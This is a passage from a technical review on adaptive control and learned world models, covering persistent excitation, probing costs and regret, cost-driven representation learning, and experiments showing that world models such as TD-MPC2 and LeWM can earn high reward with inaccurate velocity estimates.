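The estimator could separate a from b if the inputs varied in more ways. The formal condition is persistent excitation, which here requires that, for every direction (p, q) of length 1, the sum of (p·y + q·u)² over any window of some fixed length stays above a fixed positive number. Under u = −2y, the direction proportional to (2, 1) gives 2y − 2y = 0 at every step, so the condition fails however much y varies. The multiples of the true parameters also lie along this direction.

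This condition is hard to check in advance because y and u depend on what the controller learns. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, replaced it with a condition on the reference signal, the command an engineer gives the system. The controllers they studied adjust their settings until the plant responds to the reference as a chosen model would. With N unknown parameters, the settings converge exponentially to the correct values if and only if the reference contains at least N frequencies. A constant counts as one frequency and a sine wave as two, one positive and one negative. With fewer frequencies, the settings approach the set of values that match the model's response at the frequencies present.

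They demonstrated this on a noise-free plant with two settings, whose correct values were 1.5 and −1.0. With a constant reference, the settings converged to 0.85 and −0.35 from one starting point and to 1.25 and −0.75 from another. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as do the correct values, and that sum is enough to hold this plant at a constant level. With a sine wave as the reference, the settings converged to the correct values. The wrong settings would have become apparent when the reference changed, because with 0.85 and −0.35 the plant responds at little more than half the intended speed.

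In the a/b example, where noise already reveals the ratio, a constant nonzero reference is enough to reveal a and b themselves. To hold the output at 5 with the true parameters, the controller needs u = 8.33 − 2y, which is no longer proportional to y. Under this law, the estimates 2.4 and 1.2 would predict an output of 10, and the actual output of about 5 would show that they are wrong. *Self-Tuning Trackers* (Kumar and Praly, 1987) proves a general result of this kind and shows that correlated noise requires a richer reference.

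This works only because the model has no unknown constant term. If an unknown constant disturbance d might also act on the plant, the estimates 2.4, 1.2 and d = −5 also predict an output of 5, so more than one set of estimates again fits the output.

### What a probing signal costs

When the output has to stay at zero, an engineer can add a small random signal v to the input, so that u = −2y + v. The output then follows y(t+1) = 0.6v(t) + w(t+1). Because v is independent of y, the engineer can estimate b from v's effect on the next output, then calculate a from the ratio a/b.

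If the noise has variance 1 and the probe has variance s², the probe raises the output's variance from 1 to 1 + 0.36s². After T steps, the standard error of b̂ is about 1/(s√T). The table shows what is needed to reduce this error to 0.06, a tenth of the true value, if the gain stays at 2.

| Standard deviation of the probe | Rise in output variance | Steps needed | Total extra squared output |
|---|---|---|---|
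| 0.1 | 0.36% | about 27,800 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 9% | about 1,100 | 100 |
| 1 | 36% | about 280 | 100 |

A gentle probe is barely noticeable but takes a hundred times as long as the strongest one here to reach the same accuracy. Both use the same total energy, because accuracy depends only on that total. Halving the error would take four times as much energy.

Probing is wasted in pure regulation about zero, because the controller needs only the ratio of the parameters. When control effort is also penalized, the best gain depends on more than that ratio, and some probing can reduce the total loss. Theorists measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. Roughly, if probing adds E to the loss, the squared error in the gain is proportional to 1/E. Each of the T steps then adds a further loss proportional to 1/E, so the regret is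 about E + T/E, apart from constants. This is smallest when E = √T, so the regret grows like √T.

*Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) proves that no algorithm can beat this rate when the optimal policy is "uninformative". *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) explains that the optimal policy is uninformative when the data from running it contain no information about some parameter change that would alter the optimal controller. The minimum variance problem does not meet this condition, because a common rescaling of a and b cannot be detected from the data but also does not alter the law u = −2y. When control effort is penalized, the changes that the data cannot reveal do alter the best gain.

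If the regulator's ordinary operation reveals everything the controller needs, the regret can grow much more slowly, as the logarithm of T. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025), one sufficient condition for a linear system is that the engineer already knows how the input acts on it. In the example, knowing that b is 0.6 would be enough, because ordinary operation reveals a − kb for the gain k in use. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), which of the two growth rates applies to a linear system with known structure depends on whether the data identify the optimal controller, not on whether they identify every parameter.

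### From plant parameters to encoders

A learned encoder can fail in the same way as the regulator, because a system that runs well may never encounter the situations that would reveal its errors. The cart-pole network's poor velocity outputs may be an example.

The guarantees do not transfer to an image encoder, because they depend on a known model structure. Becker and colleagues knew the form of the equation and measured y and u directly, so they could show that only one number, the common multiple, remained undetermined. One extra fact can then determine that number. *Self-Tuning and Convergence of Parameter Estimates in Minimum Variance Tracking* (Kumar and Praly, 1986) includes among the estimates a coefficient whose true value is 1. With a rich enough reference, dividing all the estimates by that one recovers the true parameters. An image encoder has no such equation. Its velocity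 output can be too high for one image and too low for the next, so no single correction factor will fix it. Boyd and Sastry's count of frequencies has no obvious equivalent either, since an encoder's weights are not physical constants with true values. Even in ordinary control, a known structure is a strong assumption, and Praly and colleagues note that real systems frequently do not have the order the designer assumed.

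Probing can correct a self-tuning regulator's estimates because the regulator adjusts them to predict the plant's next output. A probe turns a hidden error in b into a prediction error, which the estimator then reduces. An encoder trained only on return has no prediction error to reduce. Random pushes on the cart would produce a wider range of velocities in the images, but they would correct the encoder's velocity outputs only if they also made the return depend on those outputs.

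## World models that earn high reward with poor velocity estimates

A world model is a learned model that predicts how latent variables change under actions. A controller can use it to compare plans before acting. For each plan, the controller computes a rollout, a sequence of predictions in which each step starts from the previous prediction. It then picks the plan with the best predicted outcome.

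In recent experiments, world models earned high rewards even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps, partly because their velocity estimates were inaccurate. This inaccuracy may be surprising, because velocity has more influence on the training objective in a world model than in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's system. In their system, the velocity outputs could affect the return only through the push at that moment. In a world model, a wrong velocity also leads to a wrong predicted position at the next step, and then to a wrong predicted reward. In theory, rewards can be enough to determine velocity.

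### What later costs reveal about velocity

A cart moves along a frictionless track, with a cost equal to its position squared. If nobody pushes the cart, its position x changes by its velocity v at every step. When x = 3 and v = −1, the current cost is 9, and it would be 9 at any velocity. The next cost does depend on velocity, and here it is 4 because the cart has moved to x = 2.

The two costs still don't determine the state, because squaring removes the sign. The first cost allows a position of 3 or −3, and the second allows a next position of 2 or −2. Four states fit:

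| Position now | Velocity | Position after one step | Position after two steps | Cost after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | −7 | 49 |
| −3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

A third cost of 1 rules out the two fast-moving states. The true state and its mirror image remain possible, and without a push they produce the same costs at every later step.

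A push can distinguish the true cart from its mirror image. Suppose the motor adds 1 to the velocity after the first step. The true cart then stays at 2 and the third cost is 4, while the mirror-image cart moves from −2 to 0 and the third cost is 0. But this works only if the direction of the motor's push is known in advance. A world model that must also learn the motor's effect can swap left and right in the position, the velocity and the push, and still predict every cost correctly.

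Later costs also provide information only about the quantities that affect them. If the cost were the velocity squared, this cart's position would never affect any cost, so we could not infer it even from an endless record of costs.

### Learning to control from costs alone

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, turned this idea into a method with guarantees. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, and Gaussian noise affects both the system and the observations. If the engineer knows the system, the best estimate of its state is a weighted sum of past observations and actions, which a Kalman filter computes. Tian and colleagues assume that the engineer does not know the system, and they learn the weights without ever training the model to predict an observation. Their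 method has four steps:

1. Apply random inputs, and record the observations, inputs and costs.
2. Fit the total cost over the next few steps as a quadratic function of the history h, which lists the past observations and inputs. The fit has the form hᵀNh plus a constant, after subtracting the known cost of the inputs.
3. Factor N into MᵀM and use z = Mh as the latent variables. The squared length of z then predicts the total cost.
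4. Fit linear dynamics and a cost function to the latent variables, and compute the best controller for that fitted model.

The method depends on adding up several costs. For the frictionless cart, a single cost x² contains no trace of velocity, but the sum of two costs does:

x² + (x + v)² = 2x² + 2xv + v²

This sum is zero only if the cart is at rest in the middle. The method's central assumption, "cost observability", requires the same of any system. Without noise or control, every nonzero state must lead to a positive total cost within a fixed number of steps. Formally, let A be the matrix that moves the state s forward by one step and Q the matrix in the cost sᵀQs. The sum

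Q + AᵀQA + (A²)ᵀQA² + …

over those steps must then be positive definite, with its smallest eigenvalue above a fixed positive number. The cart with the cost v² fails this test, because its position never contributes.

When the assumption holds, the costs determine the latent variables up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). If S is such a transformation, (SM)ᵀ(SM) equals MᵀM, so M and SM predict the same costs. For the cart, one solution is z1 = x and z2 = x + v, the present position and the next one. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives (2x + v)/√2 and v/√2. The second number is now proportional to the velocity, but every other rotation fits the costs equally well.

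The choice of rotation does not affect control as long as the encoder, the dynamics and the controller all use the same one. Tian and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the encoder's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n recorded trajectories, and its contribution to the controller's excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Learning is slower for the first few steps of each trajectory, again because of insufficient excitation, as the random inputs have not yet had time to move the state in every direction. The proof also requires a system that settles down without control, which the frictionless cart does not do, though Tian and colleagues suggest that a known stabilising controller might be enough.

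In the second part of that work, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the rotation does cause trouble in a method modelled on MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Atari games using a world model trained to predict rewards and values instead of observations. In their version, one fit finds the present latent variables from the present total cost, and another finds the next latent variables from the next total cost. The two fits can end up with different rotations. The encoder might output (x, x + v) while the dynamics output the rotated pair. Every one-step cost prediction would be correct, but a rollout would feed numbers in one set of coordinates into a function fitted to another. They solved the problem by fitting a matrix that aligns the two. MuZero avoids it by predicting costs several steps ahead.

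### Models that only need to predict values

In LQG control with cost observability, the costs determine the whole state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues that a model used for planning often needs to capture much less. Planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which replaces a guess V at each state's long-run value with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state. Two models are "value equivalent", for a chosen set of policies and guesses, if they give the same updates. The predicted next state can therefore be wrong as long as its value is right. Suppose V is the cart's two-step cost, x² + (x + v)². At position 1, velocities 0 and −2 both give a value of 2, so a model that predicts −2 when the true velocity is 0 still gets the value right. Adding guesses to the set can rule out more wrong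 models, but *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the remaining freedom as an advantage, because a model can then disregard parts of the environment unrelated to the task.

### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether successful world models get the physics right anyway. They compared three designs with different training objectives:

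- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and to predict rewards. It trains its policy on rollouts.
- TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct anything. It learns to predict the encoder's next output, the reward and the long-run return, and it chooses each action by comparing rollouts three steps long.
- LeWM learns without rewards or reconstruction. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model trained to predict the latent code of a future observation instead of its pixels. A separate planner uses the model after training.

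The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. In Pendulum and CartPole, the controller has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there, which is harder than starting with the pole nearly vertical. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a small target. The researchers trained 72 models, using four random seeds for each combination of design, task and input. The input was either images or the true state, which includes the velocities.

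They call a world model "faithful" if it meets two conditions. Different physical states must have different latent codes, and predicting forward in the latent space must give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding what happened. They test the second condition with a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode and then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without seeing any further observations. This gives a predicted code ẑ_H. The encoder also processes the observations that actually followed, which gives z_H. The score is

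LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

computed across 1,000 episodes of random actions, with more weight on latent variables that vary more. The researchers report it as a percentage.

LRC does not require the true state, so it could fail to detect that an encoder discards information. For example, an encoder could keep only a few slowly changing features, which would be easy to predict. The researchers therefore also fitted probes to predict each physical quantity from the latent variables.

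DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their LRC was low, sometimes after only a few steps. This was clearest when they learned from images. Because random actions may lead to states that a trained controller rarely visits, the researchers repeated the test on episodes from each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case except for LeWM on Reacher from images. They also used the probes to convert the rollouts into physical quantities and compared those with the true states. By this comparison, the models trained from images looked somewhat better than their LRC suggested, but high reward still occurred alongside inaccurate rollouts.

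### How poor the velocity estimates were

For models trained from images, the probes' errors were 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Each percentage is the average size of the probe's error divided by that of a control probe fitted to shuffled labels, which can do little better than guess a typical value. An error of 100% therefore means the probe found no useful information.

By this measure, the velocity estimates were poor only in comparison with the positions. If the errors are distributed in roughly the same way as the velocities, an error of 11% leaves about 0.11², or 1%, of the variance unexplained, which is an R² of about 0.99. An error of 22% corresponds to an R² of about 0.95. These networks had clearly learned something about velocity, but it is unclear whether they had learned it precisely enough for long rollouts.

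The probe results also slightly overstate how well LeWM encodes velocity. The probe for its image-based version read three consecutive latent codes instead of one, so it could infer some of the velocity from changes between codes.

As with Penkov and Ramamoorthy's cart-pole, velocity is harder to read from images than position, because it appears only as small shifts between them.

To find out how much the velocity errors matter, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained additional CartPole models that received the true cart and pole velocities alongside the images. A small network turned the two velocities into 16 numbers and combined them with the image features. In the rollout tests, these models received velocities only for the starting point and had to predict everything after that. To test the opposite case, they also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM that received only a single image,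 from which no network can work out velocity.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps (%) | Velocity error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2 | 2.28 |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8 | 9.51 |
| DreamerV3 | Images and velocities | 37.9 | 8.06 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4 | 1.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6 | 11.45 |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocities | 80.8 | 1.90 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image | 27.7 | 130.61 |
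| TD-MPC2 | One image and velocities | 79.5 | 1.81 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0 | 0.73 |
| LeWM | Three images | 96.7 | 10.16 |
| LeWM | Three images and velocities | 99.6 | 1.29 |
| LeWM | One image | 79.4 | 130.39 |
| LeWM | One image and velocities | 99.3 | 1.28 |

For TD-MPC2 with three images, adding the true velocities reduced the velocity error from about 11% to 2% and raised LRC after 10 steps from about 30% to 81%, but barely changed the reward. The version with one image and velocities earned 865 of about 1,000 possible points, nearly the same as the 878 for the model trained from true states. But the two world models were very different. LRC for the version with one image and velocities fell from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5.0% after 30, compared with 83.4% for the model trained from states.

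Giving DreamerV3 the velocities hardly changed its velocity error and made its rollouts and reward worse. The researchers suggest that this is partly due to its design, because the velocities went to the part that processes new observations but not to the part that predicts ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of accurate velocities on its reward.

### Accurate rollouts and low reward

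LeWM had the opposite problem on CartPole. With three images, its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7%, but it earned only 151 points. With the true velocities it earned 178, still far below the 757 it earned from true states.

The likely reason is the time scale, since 30 steps on this task last only 0.3 seconds and swinging up a pole takes much longer. LeWM has no learned estimate of long-run return, so its planner needs rollouts that stay accurate until the pole is close to upright, and high consistency over a fraction of a second is not enough for that.

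*world2vec* (2026), which introduces a different world model, reports a similar mismatch for LeWM on Reacher. One version of LeWM had an LRC of 95.2% over a full second but a reward of only 21, and it reached 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption behind such comparisons, that lower prediction error leads to better control.

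### Why TD-MPC2 can manage with inaccurate rollouts

TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. At the end of each rollout, a separate part of the network, the value head, estimates the return from there onward, so an action's long-term consequences can affect the choice without a long rollout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this explanation by removing the heads that predict reward and value and the one that proposes actions, while keeping the trained encoder and dynamics unchanged.

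The new planner needed another way to score rollouts, so the researchers fitted a probe that converted each predicted latent code into a physical state. The planner then chose the actions whose predicted states stayed closest to the goal, such as an upright pole with the cart in the middle. It carried out the first action, encoded the new observation and planned again. They tried planning horizons from 1 to 75 steps for the swing-up tasks and from 1 to 40 for Reacher, with three seeds for each setting.

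Planning up to 10 steps ahead did little better than random actions on Pendulum and CartPole. With at least 20 to 50 steps, models trained from true states reached about 900 points, close to the original controller's score. Models trained from images reached only about 550 points on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough to reach about 950 points, and models trained from images also solved the task.

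This is good evidence that the heads had made up for inaccurate dynamics. The same planner worked well with the models trained from states, so the method itself was not at fault. However, the probe was trained on codes from real observations and may be inaccurate if the codes in a long rollout drift away from these, so some of the lost reward could come from the probe instead of the dynamics. The scores for Pendulum and CartPole were well above random, so even the dynamics learned from images contained useful information.

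Frequent replanning also provides some protection. In a separate CartPole experiment, a planner used the exact simulator with a noisy encoder. LRC collapsed because the small initial errors grew during the rollout, but the reward could stay high because the planner encoded a new observation before each decision and discarded most of each rollout before the errors mattered. When the noise was in the simulator's transitions instead, reward and LRC fell together, while the probes still recovered the state perfectly. The dynamics can therefore be wrong even when the probe score is perfect, and a low LRC alone is not enough to tell whether the encoder or the dynamics caused it.

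### Inaccurate rollouts when the input includes velocities

Missing velocities cannot explain every case. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a released TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, trained on 30 tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. This model receives physical measurements, not images. Across these tasks, reward and LRC after 30 steps were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.11, p = 0.56). On most of the walking tasks, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero.

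With only 30 tasks, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.45 to 0.26, so a modest positive relationship remains possible. The comparison also mixes easy and difficult tasks, so it cannot show whether a more accurate model would earn more reward on any particular task. The walking results are more informative because they show that near-maximum reward is possible with hardly any consistency at 30 steps. LRC was generally lower for tasks with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53).

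In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on Pendulum. The observations contained the true state, including the angular velocity, scrambled into 32 numbers by a fixed random network. They compared the models' predicted trajectories with several simple baselines, including one that looked up the most similar recorded observation. After 10 steps, the models were significantly better than the best baseline in six of seven training settings, but after 25 steps they had no significant advantage in any.

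The researchers then changed the latent code to represent a different state and compared the resulting change in the prediction with the change in a real simulation. They scaled the error so that a model that predicted no change would have an error of 1. At 10 steps the average errors ranged from 1.29 to 1.61, which is worse than predicting no change. These models could therefore follow a trajectory reasonably well for 10 steps without responding correctly to a change in the state.

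That comparison was demanding. The test states had higher angular velocities than nearly all those that random actions produce, and Francisco and colleagues excluded them from training. The training objective had not rewarded accuracy in those states. The test also used a linear conversion from latent codes to observations, which could miss a correct response that the model encodes nonlinearly.

### Nonlinear observations as a second cause

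Even with the true velocities, TD-MPC2's rollouts from images stayed less accurate than its rollouts from states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspected that part of the remaining gap came from the complicated relationship between images and physical quantities. To test this, they replaced the CartPole images with the true state passed through up to three layers of a fixed nonlinear network. The network was invertible, so its output still determined the full state, including velocities.

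LeWM solved the task from the plain state and after one layer, but failed after two or three, and its consistency fell as well. The differences in the probe results were small. The planner succeeded with one layer, when the position error was about 0.5%, and failed with two, when the error was above 1.5%. The version trained from ordinary images also failed, with a position error slightly above 1%. So a model can receive all the information it needs and still not learn a code accurate enough for planning.

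Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, not as a law about all world models. The three tasks are simple and deterministic. Their simplicity strengthens the counterexamples in one respect, since a design that fails to learn the dynamics of a single pole is unlikely to do better with a more complicated machine. But the results do not show how common the problem is in systems with random events or many moving parts. They also do not show how much a different training objective would help, such as one with the longer prediction horizons used in the PokeWorld experiments described later.

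These experiments also do not show that the velocity errors arose because reward depended little on velocity accuracy. Reward rose only slightly when velocities were more accurate, which fits that explanation because it suggests that learning velocities more precisely would have improved TD-MPC2's reward little. But on CartPole with image inputs, the errors were almost the same for all three designs: 9.5% for DreamerV3, 10.2% for LeWM and 11.5% for TD-MPC2. LeWM never received a reward during training, so reward cannot explain its error. Difficulty in measuring small movements from images would explain all three errors. Alternatively, LeWM's objective, predicting the next latent code, may also do little to make the model learn velocity. Velocity probes on the released LeWM models can help test this.

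## Velocity missing from the prediction target

LeWM's velocity errors may come from its prediction target. The encoder encodes each image separately, and the predictor learns to output the next image's code. A sharp still image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that the code of such an image cannot determine velocity unless the positions already determine it.

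As in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's cart-pole, the learned positions are accurate but the velocities are poor. Here, though, a task that depended more on velocity would not fix the problem.

### What the code of one image can contain

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduces LeWM, whose encoder E maps an image o to a code z of 192 numbers. The predictor estimates the next code from the most recent codes and actions (three codes on some tasks, one on others). Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and actual next codes, plus a term that keeps the codes of different images spread out. Without that term, the model could reach zero loss by giving every image the same code.

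The proof needs two assumptions. Let q be the configuration, meaning all positions and angles, and let q̇ be the velocities. The image depends only on the configuration, so o = g(q), which holds for any simulator that draws without motion blur. The encoder receives one image at a time, so z = E(o). Together these give

z = E(g(q)) = h(q)

and the code is a function of the configuration alone. Now suppose that some function φ could recover the velocity from the code. Then q̇ = φ(h(q)), so the configuration alone would fix the velocity. A swinging pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions, so for a pendulum no such φ exists. The argument holds for an encoder of any size.

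The proposition rules out recovering velocity exactly from a still image, but a good estimate can still be possible. In the Cube task, a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and carries it to a target. A scripted controller produced the recordings, so an arm hovering above the cube is probably on its way down. Maes and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could predict the arm's joint velocities from a single LeWM code with a correlation of 0.39. With codes from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, the correlation was 0.85, or about 73% of the variance. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the limitation when they write that a single-image code "carries no velocity information".

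To minimise squared error, a predictor that receives only the current code has to output the average of the next codes that could follow. Suppose a cart is at position 3, and it moves right by 1 per step in half of the recordings and left by 1 in the other half. The next position is 4 or 2. If the code is the position, the best guess is 3, so the model predicts that a moving cart will stand still. A predictor that receives three codes can work out the direction by comparing them, which lowers its loss. But each code still lacks the velocity, which exists only inside the predictor.

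The other corollary is that the final velocity is an exactly insensitive direction of the cost that LeWM's planner minimizes. The planner searches for actions whose final predicted code is as close as possible to the code of a goal image, and a cart that stops at the goal has the same code at that moment as one that passes through it at speed. A cost that adds up the distance to the goal over several steps does distinguish the two, because the moving cart soon leaves the goal again. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used such a cost for LeWM and earned higher rewards than with the final code alone, although they also changed the cost to use decoded physical states.

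### Velocity probes on the released models

Zhang and colleagues tested four released LeWM models without retraining them. Besides Cube and Reacher, the tasks were PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and TwoRoom, in which a dot moves through a door into another room. They fitted linear probes and tested them on whole held-out episodes. In an earlier version, they had split the data by image, which put nearly identical neighbouring images in both the training and test sets and gave the velocity probe a falsely high R² of about 0.86.

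Probes predicted position from a single code with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98. The table shows the R² for predicting velocity from one, two and three consecutive codes, and from the true position alone.

| Task and velocity | One code | Two codes | Three codes | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, agent | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| PushT, block | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.077 |
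| Reacher, joints | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Cube, joints | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| Cube, block | −0.003 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 0.030 |
| TwoRoom, agent | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.005 | 0.077 |

The proposition fits the results for one code but does not explain the results for two or three. Two codes give two positions, and the difference between them divided by the elapsed time is the average velocity. A linear probe can do this subtraction.

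Estimating velocity from the difference between two positions may still fail if the movement between images is small compared with the errors in the positions. If the position has a standard deviation of 1 and a probe reads it with an R² of 0.95, the probe's errors have a variance of 0.05. If the object typically moves by 0.05 between images and the two errors are independent, the movement has a variance of 0.0025 and the error in the difference has a variance of 0.1. The probe would explain only about 2% of the variance in the movement. In practice, neighbouring images look alike, so their errors should partly cancel.

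PushT is one of two tasks with unusual physics or data. Zhang and colleagues found that it sets its damping parameter to zero, which in this physics engine means the strongest possible damping. A block stops as soon as nothing pushes it, so its velocity hardly affects the next image, and using velocity would do little to improve the predictor's output. A probe should still be able to detect that a block has moved between two images. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on PushT images, three-code probes recovered a little velocity information, with an R² of 0.10 for the block's velocity and 0.04 for the agent's.

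On Reacher, they trained models on recordings in which the arm received an independent random torque at every step. Three-code probes failed there too. They suggest that the velocity changed too quickly for its average between two images to give a good estimate of its latest value. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the arm as nearly frictionless. In such an arm, each torque adds to the existing velocity, so after 100 independent torques, three more would typically change the velocity by only about 17% of its usual size. When they used every image instead of every third one, the velocity R² stayed at chance, but position decoding collapsed as well, so the check was inconclusive. Their explanation also may not apply to the released Reacher model, because Maes and colleagues trained it on recordings from a trained controller.

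The linear probes may have missed information that nonlinear ones would find. In the CartPole tests described earlier, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a nonlinear probe on three LeWM codes and got a velocity error of about 10%, compared with 130% for a LeWM limited to one image. Their conditions were also easier, because the actions in their test data varied smoothly and they used every image, while Maes and colleagues used every fifth.

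But linear probes can find velocity in pairs of LeWM codes. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained their own LeWM on Cube and also held out whole episodes. Their linear probes on pairs predicted gripper velocity with a correlation of 0.44, and the correlation averaged 0.62 across gripper velocity, joint velocity and action. In three simpler tasks that Zhang and colleagues built, probes on two or three single-image codes reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.96.

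The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt the probe results. In TwoRoom, the true position explained 7.7% of the variance in velocity, while the codes explained none. But Maes and colleagues could read the position from a TwoRoom code almost perfectly with a linear probe. If the position-only test was also linear, a probe on the codes should have done about as well. The failure with two and three codes may therefore come from a fault in the probing procedure, so it is weak evidence that LeWM's codes lose information about movement.

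### Identical images with opposite velocities

Zhang and colleagues designed a matched-pair test, which they call the "kill experiment", to check whether a model's predictions depend on velocity. They give one configuration two opposite velocities, so the current images are identical. For models that also use earlier images, they generate those images by running the simulation backwards from each state. The model then predicts both futures with no further action.

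The main score is the distance between the two predicted futures divided by the distance between the two real ones. A score of 0 means the model predicts the same future for both states, and 1 means it separates them by the right amount. A second score is how often the predictions differ in the right direction, which would be half the time by chance.

The released PushT model scored 0.009 and got the direction right in 47.5% of cases, although the real futures ended up more than 230 pixels apart. However, Zhang and colleagues had switched off the damping for this test, while the model had learned from recordings in which an untouched block stops at once. Under those training conditions it is correct to predict that both blocks will stay where they are, so the result does not show that the single-image target caused the failure.

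Models that received only the current code scored exactly 0 in all six combinations of task, data and encoder. Identical inputs give identical outputs, so this score was guaranteed and confirms little beyond the correctness of the software. Models that received three codes had the same single-image target but scored 0.89 for a freely coasting ball, 1.12 for a pendulum and 0.21 for a cart-pole. A predictor can therefore use velocity even if its target does not contain it, as long as it receives several codes.

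### A separate code for motion

The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose, TI-JEPA, gives velocity its own place in the latent variables. The encoder turns each image into a pose code. A small network takes the differences between the pose codes of three consecutive images and turns them into a motion code. This network has no constant terms, so three identical images always produce a motion code of zero. The predictor receives the current pose code, motion code and action, and has to predict the next pose code and the next motion code. Velocity is now part of the target, and training needs no velocity labels. (Other researchers had built encoders on such differences before.)

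In the matched-pair test, TI-JEPA scored 0.66 for the ball, 1.07 for the pendulum and 1.15 for the cart-pole. It got the direction right in 99.5%, 62.5% and 83.5% of cases, respectively. Linear probes on the motion code predicted the true velocity with correlations of 0.57, 0.88 and 0.30, in the same order.

A larger encoder, of the type LeWM uses, raised the cart-pole correlation from 0.30 to 0.91. Yet the model's predictions differed in the right direction in only 21% of 150 pairs, and retraining gave 23%. These figures are too far below 50% to be noise. The scoring may be at fault, since Zhang and colleagues mention an unresolved problem with the sign convention. If the scoring is correct, the predictor reverses the effect of the velocity contained in its motion code.

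On Reacher, the motion code failed to predict the true velocity at all. TI-JEPA's matched-pair score was 2.17, compared with 0.06 for the three-code model, and Zhang and colleagues present this as their largest advantage. But the score counts any difference between the two predictions when the motion is reversed, including a wrong one. The predicted futures were more than twice as far apart as they should have been, and the direction was right in only 52.5% of 80 pairs.

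### Stopping at a goal

Performance on many control tasks does not show whether a planner has velocity information. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a task in which the ball, pendulum or cart-pole has to reach a goal and stop there. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples new ones near them and repeats. In an early version, a planner without any velocity information could succeed with one very large corrective push, so they limited the strength of the actions before running the final tests.

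The first evaluation compared TI-JEPA with a model that received only the current code. With replanning after each observation, TI-JEPA's average final distance from the goal was 23% lower for the ball, 55% lower for the pendulum and 64% lower for the cart-pole. A separate evaluation also included the three-code model. Distances are not comparable between the two evaluations, so the table gives TI-JEPA's result for each.

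| Task | One code | TI-JEPA, same evaluation | Three codes | TI-JEPA, same evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| Pendulum | 0.647 | 0.292 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Cart-pole | 0.490 | 0.178 | 0.240 | 0.175 |

The large gains show that some information about velocity is much better than none, but not that a separate motion code is better than a short history, because the three-code model came closer to the goal than TI-JEPA on two of the three tasks. TI-JEPA also met the strict success criterion in only 5% of attempts with the ball, 27% with the pendulum and 20% with the cart-pole. This version of the ball task may not measure velocity knowledge well, since even a reference planner that knew the true velocity had an average final distance of 0.275, no better than TI-JEPA's.

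The cart-pole result also shows that a probe score can be a poor measure of usefulness. On cart-pole, the motion code had its lowest correlation with the true velocity, 0.30, but the planner gained the most from it there.

Zhang and colleagues also tried planning in PushT with its normal damping. An expert moved the block about 120 pixels, while the planners moved it only 1 to 4 pixels with every model tested and almost never succeeded. These results are not evidence for or against TI-JEPA, because none of the planners could do the task well enough for a better velocity estimate to matter.

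### Missing information and missing incentive

Penkov and Ramamoorthy's perceptor received four images, so it probably lacked a strong enough incentive to extract velocity from them. A task that penalized velocity errors more heavily might have taught the same network to output more accurate velocities. Changing the task can't do this for an encoder that receives only one image, so the model has to combine at least two images somewhere, as TI-JEPA does in its motion code.

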